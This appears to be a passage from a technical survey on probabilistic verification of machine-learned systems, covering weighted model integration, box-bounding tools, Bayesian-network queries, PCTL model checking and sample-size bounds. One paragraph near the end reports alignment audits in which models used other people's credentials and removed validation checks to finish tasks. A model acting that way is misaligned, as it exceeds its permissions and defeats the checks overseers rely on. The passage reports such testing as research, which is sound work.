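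Kawamoto left algorithms for testing and model checking these formulas to future work, because there can be infinitely many worlds and nobody can list every input an attacker might choose. Precision and recall on a single labelled test set can be computed by counting, but robustness must hold for every test set within distance ε.

Later languages had methods for evaluating queries, but covered narrower classes of questions. From 2021 onwards, Arenas and colleagues developed logics for classifiers with yes/no features, including decision trees. According to Grohe and colleagues, these logics can also refer to the nodes of a tree, and their queries can be evaluated with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values that satisfy a formula. Unlike FO(R, F), these logics don't require the number of features to be fixed in advance.

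VNN-LIB is a standard query language for neural network verification tools. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives the new version a formal grammar and defines precisely what each query means. A query can now refer to several networks, so an analyst can compare a learned network with a reference network directly. It can also refer to hidden layers, which FO(R, F) does not allow. The definition takes the network's meaning from its storage format, and a simple transformation gives the version for exact real numbers. Computers round their results, so a proof that two functions over the real numbers never differ by more than ε does not automatically cover the programs that the bank runs.

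## Computing the probability of a property from the model itself

A first-order query can show that two systems disagree about some possible applicant, but not how often such applicants will turn up. To calculate that without sampling, the bank has to combine the systems with a probability distribution over applicants. *Weighted model integration* (WMI) does this with a logical formula that defines a region of possible applicants and a weight function that gives the density of applicants at each point. The integral of the weight function over the region is the probability that the formula is true. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) uses WMI as a single method for checking many properties of many kinds of learned system. The method requires white-box access because the formula contains the learned system's weights.

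### A comparison worked by hand

Suppose each applicant has two scores, x and y, spread evenly over the unit square. The reference model approves an applicant when x + y exceeds 1, and the learned system does so when x + y exceeds 1.1. The weight is 1 everywhere in the square, so the probability of any region is its area.

The reference approves a triangle with two sides of length 1, which has area 1²/2 = 0.500. The learned system approves a triangle with sides of 0.9, which has area 0.9²/2 = 0.405. Everyone in the smaller triangle is also in the larger one, so the systems disagree only on the strip between the two lines:

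0.500 − 0.405 = 0.095

A conditional probability is a ratio of two such integrals. Among the applicants whom the reference approves, the learned system refuses 0.095/0.500, or 19%.

The formula can also contain true/false variables. If a quarter of all applicants have a guarantor and both systems approve all of these, the probability of disagreement is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.095 ≈ 0.071. The general definition has the same form, a sum of integrals:

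WMI(Δ, w) = Σ_μ ∫_μ w(x) dx

Δ is the formula and w is the weight. Each μ assigns true or false to every basic condition in Δ so that Δ is satisfied and the assignment is arithmetically possible. For example, no μ can make "x + y > 1.1" true and "x + y > 1" false. The numerical conditions must be linear, so each μ describes a region with flat sides. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes WMI as a generalisation of weighted model counting, which adds up the weights of true/false assignments and has no continuous variables.

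The weights do not have to add up to 1, because a common factor cancels in the ratio. In one of Morettin and colleagues' examples, the total weight is 13/24 and the weight where a condition A holds is 1/6, so the probability of A is (1/6)/(13/24) = 4/13.

### From a trained system to two integrals

The analyst starts by writing the predictor as a formula. A ReLU neuron with input x, weight w and bias b becomes

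(h = w × x + b) ∧ (y = h if h > 0, otherwise y = 0)

and a network is a long "and" of such formulas. A decision tree becomes a nest of "if … then … else" conditions, and a random forest adds a formula for combining its trees. The logistic function at the end of many scorers is not linear, but a yes/no decision does not need it, since a probability above 0.5 simply means a sum above 0.

The user then encodes the distribution over inputs. Morettin and colleagues learn this distribution from data with a *density estimation tree*, which divides the input space into boxes and gives each box a constant density. Most exact solvers also accept densities that are polynomial in each region, but normal distributions need approximate integration.

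The property has two parts, a precondition on the cases that matter and a postcondition that should hold for them. The solver calculates

P(postcondition | precondition) = WMI(precondition ∧ postcondition, w) / WMI(precondition, w)

and compares the result with a threshold k. With k = 1 this is almost the "for every" query of first-order logic, except that it ignores exceptions of probability 0, such as a single exact income.

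A lower threshold is often the only reasonable one. If any applicants are close to the line where a classifier's decision changes, a tiny change in their data will reverse some decisions. Almost every useful classifier would therefore fail a requirement that no small change ever reverses a decision.

### Five properties in one language

| Property | Precondition | Postcondition | Worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
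| Equivalence | none | both systems make the same decision | 0.905 |
| Local robustness | the input is within ε of a given applicant | the decision is the same as for that applicant | 0.875 |
| Robustness to noise | a second input is the first plus random noise | both inputs get the same decision | 0.953 |
| Monotonicity | the first input is lower than the second | the first score is lower than the second | 0.76 |
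| Group fairness | the applicant belongs to the group (then: does not belong) | the system approves | 0.306/0.405 ≈ 0.756 |

The worked examples are invented, and all except the one for monotonicity use the two systems on the unit square. In the local robustness example, the learned system approves an applicant with x = y = 0.6, and ε is 0.1. The square around her has area 0.04, and a corner of it with area 0.005 lies below the approval line, so the chance of a refusal is 0.125. In the noise example, applicants overstate x by a random amount between 0 and 0.1.

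WMI can check monotonicity for the tiny scorer whose score falls above an income of €60,000. If incomes are evenly distributed between 0 and €100,000, WMI can compute how often the higher of two incomes gets the lower score. In units of €10,000, the pairs of incomes with i < j form a triangle of area 50. The higher income gets the lower score in a part of area 12, of which 8 comes from pairs with both incomes above €60,000. The order is therefore wrong for 24% of pairs (12/50).

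This query concerns two applicants at once. To make them independent draws from the same population, the analyst copies the formula with new variable names and multiplies the weights. This technique, called *self-composition*, can double the number of dimensions in the integral. Morettin and colleagues also use it for individual fairness, which they define as giving *similar* applicants the same decision.

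Group fairness is a ratio of two conditional probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) gives 0.8 as a common lower limit. Suppose x is evenly distributed between 0 and 0.8 in the protected group and between 0 and 1 in everyone else. The reference then approves 40% of the protected group and 50% of the others, a ratio of exactly 0.8. The learned system approves 30.6% and 40.5%, a ratio of 0.756. It fails the test solely because it is stricter than the reference by the same amount for everyone.

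### What the exact solver could handle

Morettin and colleagues first tried the method on a small artificial problem. A network with two hidden layers of eight neurons used weekly hours, years of experience and hourly wage to predict whether a person earns over $35,000 a year. They generated two versions of the data, one with lower hourly wages for women. They did not give the network gender as an input, and its accuracy reached 0.9 on both versions.

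A bank could not have told the two networks apart by accuracy, but their other properties differed. The network trained on unbiased data violated monotonicity in one feature for about 20% of pairs. (This feature is the hourly wage according to the text, but the weekly hours according to a figure caption.) The network trained on biased data learned to be monotone in all three features and was more robust when people overstated their experience, but its group-fairness ratio fell sharply as its accuracy rose during training.

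The timing tests used a larger network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, again with three inputs. For each of 100 test cases, the solver had to decide whether a random input within ε of the case would get a different decision with probability above 0.1. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so ε = 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation. The average times in seconds, on a machine with 28 cores, were as follows:

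| ε | Decision never changes | Changes with probability below 0.1 | Changes with probability above 0.1 | Same cases as previous column, with partitioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16 | 154 | 624 | 469 |
| 0.15 | 50 | 749 | 2,105 | 1,000 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 1,618 | 5,067 | 2,744 |

*Partitioning* divides the search into up to 16 parts and stops as soon as the changes found so far exceed the limit, so it helps only when the case fails. All these times were measured with *bound propagation*, which calculates the range of each neuron's input from the range of the system's inputs. A neuron that is always on or always off in that range no longer splits the region in two. At ε = 0.1, bound propagation reduced the average time from 276 to 71 seconds for the network, and from 230 to 1.4 seconds for a random forest of 20 trees.

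The most relevant test for copies compared the network with a smaller forest of eight trees, meant as a lightweight substitute for it. At ε = 0.1, the two agreed throughout the neighbourhoods of 78 of the 100 cases, which the solver took 14 seconds on average to show. In the neighbourhoods of 12 cases, they disagreed with probability above 0.1, and the solver took an average of 83 minutes for each, or 51 minutes with partitioning.

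These checks are all local. A box that extends 0.2 in each direction from the centre of the distribution contains only about 0.4% of the population, and boxes elsewhere contain less. The experiments did not include the population-wide comparison from the worked example, which would be far harder for this network and forest. Counting disagreements on test cases gives a rough answer much faster. The network classified every test case correctly and the forest classified 88% correctly, so if both figures come from the same test set, the two disagree on 12% of it.

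Morettin and colleagues identify two causes of the long running times. The number of regions grows with the number of neurons or tree splits, and listing them all is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Each integral also becomes harder to compute as the number of variables grows, which is why the timing tests used only three inputs. The solver could hardly handle the ten-input credit scorer from earlier examples unless its network were very small.

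### FairSquare and bounds from boxes

The bank can check whether the systems disagree on at most 10% of applicants without computing the exact figure of 0.095. It can divide the square into small boxes. The total probability of the boxes entirely inside the strip of disagreement is a lower bound on the strip's probability, and adding the probability of the boxes partly inside gives an upper bound.

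| Grid | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0 | 0.190 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.048 | 0.143 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.086 | 0.105 |
| 200 × 200 | 0.090 | 0.0998 |

The finest grid is enough to prove that the systems disagree on less than 10% of applicants. Boxes are convenient because, when the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of one-dimensional probabilities.

FairSquare, which predates the WMI framework, applied this idea to group fairness. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2016) had described fairness as a property to prove about a program together with a model of the population. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) then presented FairSquare, which splits the fairness ratio into four joint probabilities, such as the probability that a person belongs to the minority, is qualified and gets hired. A logic solver searches for a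 box in which one of these descriptions holds throughout, and another in which it fails throughout. FairSquare uses the boxes' probabilities to tighten its bounds and repeats the search until the bounds on the ratio are tight enough to decide whether the program is fair.

FairSquare proves its verdicts. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), which presents a sampling-based alternative called VeriFair, acknowledges that FairSquare offers the stronger guarantee because it never gives a wrong answer. But FairSquare is slow because each call to the logic solver takes a lot of computation.

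Boetius and colleagues replaced the logic solver with bound propagation and repeated splitting of the boxes. Their algorithm, PV, needed less than a minute for problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. On a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an older tool. Its input format should also let an analyst compare two networks by joining them into one, as for a first-order query.

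PV can fail to finish when the true value lies exactly on the threshold. The reference on the unit square has a fairness ratio of exactly 0.80, so PV might keep tightening its bounds around 0.80 without ever deciding whether the reference passes. Lowering the threshold slightly, to 0.799, solves this. The proofs also don't account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

### Larger networks

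Boxes work badly with many inputs. In two dimensions, a grid with 100 divisions per side has about 100 boxes along a boundary line, but with ten inputs the number is on the order of 100⁹. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, reduce the problem by first sampling near the boundary and then placing the cuts there. For nine ACAS Xu networks, with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, they obtained upper and lower bounds on the probability of safe behaviour that differed by 0.015 to 0.076. This took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes.

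For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. A gap of 0.65 is too wide to show much about safety. It was that wide because the program set aside every undecided box with a probability below 0.001, leaving at least 650 of them. According to the paper, the method still handles high-dimensional inputs poorly in the worst case.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on neurons instead of inputs, dividing the problem into cases where a neuron is on or off until the bounds are tight enough. They asked whether an image classifier keeps its decision with probability at least 0.95 when random noise disturbs a given image. For networks with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and a limit of two minutes per case, their better version for this type of network settled 57% of cases on handwritten digits and all cases on small colour photographs, while PV settled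 7% and 43%. On the five-input ACAS Xu networks, PV settled 92% and BaB-prob 48%, so the better choice depends on the number of inputs.

These results are less exact than those of WMI. Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probability of each case by random sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems. Each query covers the surroundings of one input, not a population, as in Morettin and colleagues' timing tests. For the object detector TinyYOLO, *NNV3* (2026) uses a simpler substitute network and estimates its error from a set of test cases, so the guarantee is only statistical. Even the networks with ten hidden layers have only about ten million weights, whereas a language model such as Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion.

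### When the input distribution is uncertain

The main objection to all these methods is that the probability holds only for the assumed distribution of inputs. The two systems on the unit square show how much this matters:

| Applicants | Density | Probability of disagreement | Refusals among those the reference approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| evenly distributed | 1 | 0.095 | 19% |
| mostly strong | 4xy | 0.076 | 9% |
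| mostly weak | 4(1 − x)(1 − y) | 0.057 | 34% |

Every row uses the same systems. If all applicants lay in the strip between the two lines, the systems would disagree on every one.

Morettin and colleagues use a uniform distribution when no better information is available. This is a strong assumption about the population, and it depends on the limits the analyst sets. If incomes may range up to €1 million, a uniform distribution puts half of the applicants above €500,000.

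A distribution learned from data is usually better, but it is still an estimate. In the income study, the density estimation tree had 10,000 records and had to keep 1,000 to 2,000 of them in each box, so it described the whole population with five to ten boxes. Morettin and colleagues call the resulting probabilities exact. The integration is exact, but the probabilities are still estimates for the population.

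An analyst who can bound the error in the assumed distribution can also bound the error in the answer. Suppose the total variation distance between the assumed and the true distribution is at most 0.02. The probability of disagreement then lies between 0.075 and 0.115. The 19% in the first row could be off by four percentage points, because it concerns only half of the applicants. But this distance is hard to establish from records when there are many variables.

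It is easier to repeat the calculation for several plausible populations. The answer for any mixture of them lies between the lowest and highest results. If the new branch's applicants are a mixture of the three populations in the table, the systems disagree on between 5.7% and 9.5% of them. But the bank must be confident that its list of populations is wide enough.

A bank that already has 10,000 representative records could also run both systems on them and count how often they disagree. If the true disagreement rate is 0.095, this estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.006 and would need no model of the population. An exact integral over a density learned from the same records may well be less accurate. The integral is more useful for populations the bank has no records of yet, such as applicants at a branch it plans to open, and for disagreements so rare that 10,000 records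 might contain none.

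## Queries about Bayesian networks and about behaviour over time

Weighted model integration needs a distribution over applicants, which analysts often write as a *Bayesian network*, also called a belief network, the term Chan and Darwiche use. Arrows lead from each variable, the *parent*, to those that depend on it directly, and each variable has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a full combination of values, so the answers are always coherent. A Bayesian network can be the reference for a learned system or, since programs often fit the arrows and tables to data, the system under test.

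In a standard textbook example, a student's SAT score depends on her intelligence, and her grade depends on both her intelligence and the difficulty of the course. The strength of her recommendation letter depends only on her grade. An intelligent student on a difficult course gets a high grade with probability 0.5, a medium one with probability 0.3 and a low one with probability 0.2.

### BayesL

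Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2025), in *BayesL*, propose a query language for such networks. A query about structure looks like this:

IDP(Int, Let | Gra)

The query tests whether intelligence and the letter are independent given the grade. The answer depends only on the arrows. Here it is "yes", because the only path from intelligence to the letter is a chain through the grade. A "yes" justifies weakening in TNDPQ if the system follows the network. A "no", as with causal labels, shows only that the arrows allow a dependence, which the numbers in the tables could cancel out. Nicoletti and colleagues go too far when they interpret a "no" in a network for diagnosing printer faults as showing that two variables are dependent.

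A query about a conditional probability is

P(Dif = high | Let = weak)

which asks how likely it is that the course was difficult if the letter is weak. The condition can join different variables with "or", as in "a good SAT score or a high grade", which TNDPQ does not allow in a condition list. Adding "≥ 0.7" turns the query into a yes/no question.

For a what-if query, the analyst adds a change in square brackets:

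P(Let = strong | Gra > low ∧ SAT = good) ≥ 0.7 [Gra = high | Int = high, Dif = high ↦ 0.9]

This raises the table entry for a high grade from 0.5 to 0.9 before the calculation. The other two entries in the row shrink in proportion, to 0.06 and 0.04, so the row still adds up to 1. The probability of a strong letter is then about 0.81, and the answer is yes.

The paper's opening example of a what-if query is less useful. It makes the same change and asks for the probability of a strong letter *given a high grade*. The letter depends only on the grade, so changing how often students get high grades cannot affect this probability.

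The program evaluates a query from the inside out. It makes any what-if changes on a copy of the network. For a compound condition such as "Gra > low ∧ SAT = good", it adds true/false variables whose tables contain only 0 and 1, so that a standard algorithm, such as *variable elimination* or *rejection sampling*, can treat the condition as an ordinary variable. Variable elimination sums over the other variables one at a time and gives an exact answer. Rejection sampling generates random cases and discards those that do not meet the condition, so it works badly when the condition is rare.

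All queries except those about structure are NP-hard, but many are fast in practice. On a medical network with 1,041 variables, Nicoletti and colleagues computed simple probabilities in less than a second. Calculating the most probable type and pathology of a disease after a severe finding took 152 seconds. Variable elimination ran out of memory when they asked for the most probable values of all the variables.

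### Markov chains and PCTL

A Bayesian network of this kind describes a single case. For a system that acts in steps, such as a program that can retry a failed task, the usual model is a *Markov chain*. It consists of states and, for each state, the probabilities of the possible next states. Its main assumption is that the next state depends only on the current one.

Suppose a program attempts a task. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90, fails for good with probability 0.02, and leads to another attempt with probability 0.08. Success and failure are *terminal states*, which the chain never leaves.

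Analysts state requirements for such chains in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994. The requirement that the program eventually succeeds with probability at least 0.97 is

P≥0.97 [F success]

where F means "eventually". To check it, let p be the probability of eventual success. The program either succeeds at once or returns to where it started, so

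p = 0.90 + 0.08 × p

which gives p = 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978. The requirement holds. PCTL can also limit the number of steps. The probability of success within two attempts is 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.972, which is still enough, but a single attempt is not.

For larger chains, programs such as PRISM and Storm solve one equation of this kind per state. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reviews 25 years of this work and its applications.

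Many learned systems choose actions with partly random results. The model is then a *Markov decision process*, which has a separate set of probabilities for each action. Gross (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, explains that a fixed policy, or rule for choosing actions, turns this process into a Markov chain. An analyst can therefore check a trained robot controller by combining it with a model of its surroundings. In Gross's example, a robot on a slippery grid reaches the intended tile with probability 0.8 and otherwise drifts sideways, so the proof depends on both that probability and the controller.

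*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies the same logic to language models. If each state of the Markov chain is the whole text so far, the Markov assumption holds automatically, but the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the text. So it helps that, as the paper notes, a checker can explore the chain without building all of it first.

### When the probabilities are estimates

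The 0.90 in the example may itself be estimated from data. If the true success rate is 0.88 and the failure rate is 0.04, the probability of eventual success is 0.88/0.92, or about 0.957, and the requirement fails. If the success rate is 0.88 but the retry rate rises by 0.02 instead, the probability is 0.88/0.90, still about 0.978, and the requirement holds. The requirement holds only when the ratio of failures to successes is at most 3 to 97. With retries fixed at 0.08, the failure rate can be at most 0.0276, so an error of 0.008 in that rate can reverse the result.

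Chains with many retries are even more sensitive to small errors in the step probabilities. Suppose a system succeeds with probability 0.015 per attempt, fails with probability 0.005 and otherwise tries again. It eventually succeeds with probability 0.015/0.020 = 0.75. If a copy has 0.010 for both probabilities, each is off by only 0.005, but the copy eventually succeeds with probability 0.50. Checking single steps against a tolerance therefore gives little information about the error in the final outcome.

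Maaz and Chan (2025), in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, consider chains whose probabilities come from a learned model that takes the features of a case as input. The model can be a linear or logistic regression, a set of decision trees or a ReLU network. They look for the lowest or highest result over all cases in a given range, such as all patients over 65. The general formula for eventual success is

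p = π(I − Q)⁻¹R

π contains the starting probabilities, Q the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and R the probabilities of moving from these states to success. In the one-state example, Q is 0.08 and R is 0.90. (As printed, Maaz and Chan's definition counts every exit from the unfinished states, which always gives 1.)

The difficulty is that both p and the retry probability now depend on the case, and the equation multiplies them. An optimisation problem with such products of two unknowns is a *bilinear program*, and these are hard to solve. Maaz and Chan reduce the search by first working out limits for each unknown. Suppose a small decision tree distinguishes three kinds of task:

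| Task | Success | Retry | Failure | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.978 |
| Hard | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.957 |
| Slow | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.988 |

The method then works as follows:

1. It finds the range of each output of the learned model, here 0.85 to 0.90 for success and 0.08 to 0.14 for retries.
2. It converts these into ranges for the chain's probabilities, which are the same in this example.
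3. It derives a rough range for the result from general facts about Markov chains, here 0 to 1.
4. It narrows this range by calculating with intervals. The lower limit becomes 0.85/0.92, or about 0.924, and the upper limit stays at 1.
5. It gives all these limits to a standard solver, which finds the exact minimum of 0.957.

The limit of 0.924 is too low because it combines the success rate of slow tasks with the retry rate of the others. If the requirement were 0.95, the limits alone would therefore be inconclusive, and only the solver could show that every kind of task meets it.

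In tests on randomly generated problems, the method averaged 0.7 seconds for decision trees of depth 6, compared with 82 seconds when Maaz and Chan gave the whole problem directly to the same solver. At depth 8, the times were 1.7 and 665 seconds. Nearly all of the gain at that depth came from the rough range in step 3, and step 4 made no noticeable difference. With neural networks, the direct approach never finished within the time limit. The new method solved every case with one hidden layer and most with two, but it often ran out of time on networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, which are tiny by current standards.

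Maaz and Chan also applied the method to patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, using data on 22,017 Canadian cases. A decision tree predicts a patient's condition on leaving hospital from age, sex, details of the arrest and the time to defibrillation. A Markov chain with 20 states then models the patient's later years to calculate the total *net monetary benefit*, which is the money value placed on health minus costs. The best-case benefit was about 50% higher for men than for women.

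This compares the most favourable male and female profiles, so it does not show that the average man benefits 50% more. It also does not test the hardest part of the method, because only the starting state depended on the learned model. The chain's later probabilities and values came from the literature and were the same for every patient. Maaz and Chan point out that the bilinear equation disappears in this case.

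### Several models that depend on one another

In larger systems, one model may depend on a probability that can only be computed from another. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check such models together. Its framework, ULTIMATE, works out which queries to answer first and uses the results in the models that depend on them. It estimates the remaining parameters from logs, either as simple averages or by Bayesian updating.

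The main example is a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. One model gives the probability that the robot picks up the coat within 90 seconds. Another describes learned classifiers that detect whether the person is comfortable, and a third determines how often to use each classifier. A fourth describes the dressing itself and determines whether the robot dresses the person slowly or quickly. The learned classifiers enter these models only through their accuracy rates, so the analysis is no more reliable than the data used to estimate those rates.

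The dressing model also has to convert the probability it receives from the monitoring model. The monitoring model assumes that the person is comfortable half the time and returns the probability that she is comfortable *and* the monitor recognises it. The dressing model uses the probability that the monitor recognises it *given that* she is comfortable, so it applies the elimination rule for "and" and divides the returned probability by 0.5.

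Two models can depend on each other. For example, a motion sensor works better in bright light, and the lighting responds to what the sensor detects. If x is the probability of detection and y is the probability of bright light, the invented equations x = 0.6 + 0.3y and y = 0.2 + 0.5x give x ≈ 0.78 and y ≈ 0.59. ULTIMATE sets up and solves such systems automatically. More complicated equations can have several solutions, and the proof that the algorithm is correct assumes that the solver returns the relevant one.

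Calinescu and colleagues checked sample properties in five case studies, each in about three seconds or less on a laptop. But the framework uses a single value for each estimated parameter, so if it used 0.90 where the true rate was 0.88, its answer would not indicate the error.

### Learning a model in order to check it

Often there is no Markov model of a system, but there are records of its behaviour. A program can then learn a Markov chain from the records and check the chain. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) does this for several systems, including a real water treatment plant. The title puts "Verifying" in quotation marks because the check establishes a property of the system only if the learned model is correct.

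The plant's logs contain 25 sensor readings and 26 software variables, far too many for a small chain. The method therefore starts with the yes/no facts in the property, such as whether a water level is above its limit, and reduces each log entry to these facts. It learns a chain from the reduced logs and checks the property. If the chain violates the property, a statistical test compares the violation with the system's actual behaviour. If the violation looks like an artefact of the simplified model, the method adds another yes/no fact and learns a new chain.

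If the chain satisfies the property, there is no such test, and Wang and colleagues leave validating the model to experts or further statistics. This case is riskier, since wrongly concluding that a system is safe is usually worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues also cite *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016), an empirical study that found that results from learned models could differ significantly from the true ones.

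A learned chain can answer one query correctly and another incorrectly. Suppose a program's first attempt succeeds with probability 0.90 and fails with probability 0.02, but every later attempt succeeds with probability 0.50 and fails with probability 0.42. After any attempt, the program retries with probability 0.08. If the learner treats all attempts as one state, it estimates a success rate of 0.868 and a failure rate of 0.052. The chain gives the correct probability of eventual success, 0.943. But it also gives 0.943 for a program that has already had to retry once, when the true probability is 0.50/0.92, or about 0.54.

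*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces TraceToChain, which learns chains from the logs of language-model agents and tests whether the current state is enough to predict the next one. One test compares the predicted and observed times to success. The other checks whether a chain based on the last two states fits clearly better than one based only on the current state. In 15 sets of artificial logs where the last two states mattered, the timing test accepted the simpler chain every time and the second test rejected it every time, so comparing overall success times alone would have missed the error.

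TraceToChain also reports how uncertain its estimates are. For seven agent frameworks, the 95% intervals for the probabilities of moving between states had a median width of about 0.11, but an error of 0.008 was enough to reverse the verdict in the earlier example. These tests used synthetic logs, and the paper leaves raw logs from standard agent benchmarks to future work.

Other methods collect new data instead of relying on existing logs. The learning algorithm in *ProbGuard* (2025) samples an agent's runs to bring the learned chain within a stated error for a given property, with a stated confidence. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, let the learner choose the inputs, so it can try behaviour the logs do not cover. With about the same amount of data, their models were more accurate than those of a leading method that uses fixed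 logs.

However, they guarantee only that the model becomes correct as the amount of data approaches infinity. Tappler and colleagues note that complete testing of a black-box system is impossible without an upper limit on its number of states. For example, a coffee machine could work normally for the first 1,000 coins and then stop, and a test with 999 coins would not reveal this.

### Sampling runs directly

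*Statistical model checking* does not use a learned model. As in TPTND, the checker counts outcomes over many runs, but here each outcome is whether a whole run satisfies the property. She still needs independent and representative runs, but a wrong assumption about states cannot distort the result. If 978 of 1,000 runs succeed, the exact 95% interval is about 0.967 to 0.986, which still includes values below 0.97. The closer the true probability is to the threshold, the more runs she needs.

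The choice of confidence interval also matters. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many tools use statistical methods that give wrong results more often than stated. For example, if all 50 runs succeed, the simplest textbook interval has zero width, so it appears to show that the success rate is exactly 1. But a system with a true rate of 0.96 would succeed in all 50 runs about 13% of the time.

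Wang and colleagues list other drawbacks of sampling. It cannot easily check properties without a time limit, because every run has to stop at some point. It also does not show why a property holds, and the checker has to start again for each new property. Starting again is less of a problem if the analyst keeps the full logs, because she can often count a different event in the same runs.

A learned chain is most clearly useful for estimating the probability of rare failures. Suppose a failure requires three unlikely steps in a row, each with probability 0.01. It happens once in a million runs, so a sample of 10,000 will probably not contain it. If the system often reaches the same intermediate states in other ways, those 10,000 runs may be enough to estimate the probability of each step, and the product of the three estimates is the chain's estimate for the failure. This product is correct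 only if the Markov assumption holds for these steps.

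## What a limited set of observations can establish

More trials make an estimated rate more precise. But a sample may contain only a few of the possible condition lists, lack information about which events occur together, or leave out the inputs on which the system goes wrong, and more trials alone often won't fix these gaps.

### Precision

Suppose a system approves applicants at an unknown rate p, and a checker observes the rate p̂ in n independent trials. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance of a large error:

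Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the checker sets the right side to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²) ≈ 3.689 / (2ε²)

This gives 738 trials for ε = 0.05 and about 18,400 for ε = 0.01. Because ε is squared, five times the precision requires 25 times as many trials.

Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds for every p and every sample size. The usual normal approximation requires about half as many trials, even in the worst case of p = 0.5: 385 for a margin of error of 0.05 and 9,604 for a margin of 0.01, both at 95% confidence.

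All these figures assume independent trials. If the 738 applicants are 369 couples, and the decisions on the two partners in each couple have a correlation of 0.5, the sample provides only as much information as 492 independent applicants.

When no failures have been observed, the *rule of three* gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For a thousand trials this bound is 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

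Searching for failures deliberately often takes less effort. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes "auditor agents", which are AI systems that keep changing a task to provoke misbehaviour, because some serious failures are too rare to appear in ordinary use. These agents found models that used other people's credentials or removed validation checks to finish a task. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't be used to estimate the failure rate because the auditor chooses the cases.

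### Comparing whole distributions

A checker may want to compare a whole distribution with a reference, for example to see whether the new branch's applicants resemble the head office's. If each applicant has ten features with four possible values each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The table shows how the required sample size grows with the number of outcomes, k. Here ε is the total variation distance the test should detect, and the formulas omit constant factors.

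| Task | Order of sample size | For k = 1,048,576 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a sample with a known distribution | √k/ε² | about 102,000 |
| Compare two unknown distributions | the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε² | about 222,000 |
| Estimate a whole distribution | k/ε² | about 105 million |

Paninski proved the first bound in 2008 for a reference that gives all outcomes the same probability, and Valiant and Valiant extended it to other references in 2014. Chan, Diakonikolas, Valiant and Valiant proved the bound for two unknown distributions, also in 2014.

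Paninski's method can work even when most outcomes never appear in the sample, because it relies on coincidences, or draws that match. If all k outcomes are equally likely, two random draws match with probability 1/k. If the distribution is at distance ε from this, they match with probability at least (1 + 4ε²)/k. A sample of n draws contains about n²/2 pairs, so coincidences start to appear when n is near √k. For the same reason, a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing a shared birthday.

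These tests separate an exact match from a distance of at least ε, but they may give either verdict in between. This is a serious drawback for checking copies, because a retrained system is almost never an exact match. Valiant and Valiant showed in 2011 that reliably accepting small differences and rejecting larger ones requires a sample of order k/log k at fixed tolerances. This is nearly proportional to k, the number of outcomes.

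### Coverage

The same ten features also produce 1,048,576 complete condition lists. If a scorer reports its probability for each list, the bank needs one query per list. At a thousand queries a second, the bank can record every answer in 18 minutes.

If the system outputs only decisions, and these vary randomly from run to run, the bank has to estimate each list's rate by counting decisions over repeated runs. At 738 runs per list it needs about 774 million runs, and up to 5% of the estimated rates could still be off by more than 0.05. To have 95% confidence in all the rates at once, it can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of lists. The formula then gives 3,511 runs per list, or 3.7 billion in total. A system that always makes the same decision for the same list needs only one run per list.

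Ceragioli and Primiero also allow entries such as "married or divorced". If each of ten features has four basic values, an entry can allow any of 15 non-empty sets of values, so there are 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, condition lists. An analyst can calculate the answers for most of these from the complete lists and their shares of the population. But each further feature multiplies the number of complete lists by four, and a feature such as exact income makes that number infinite.

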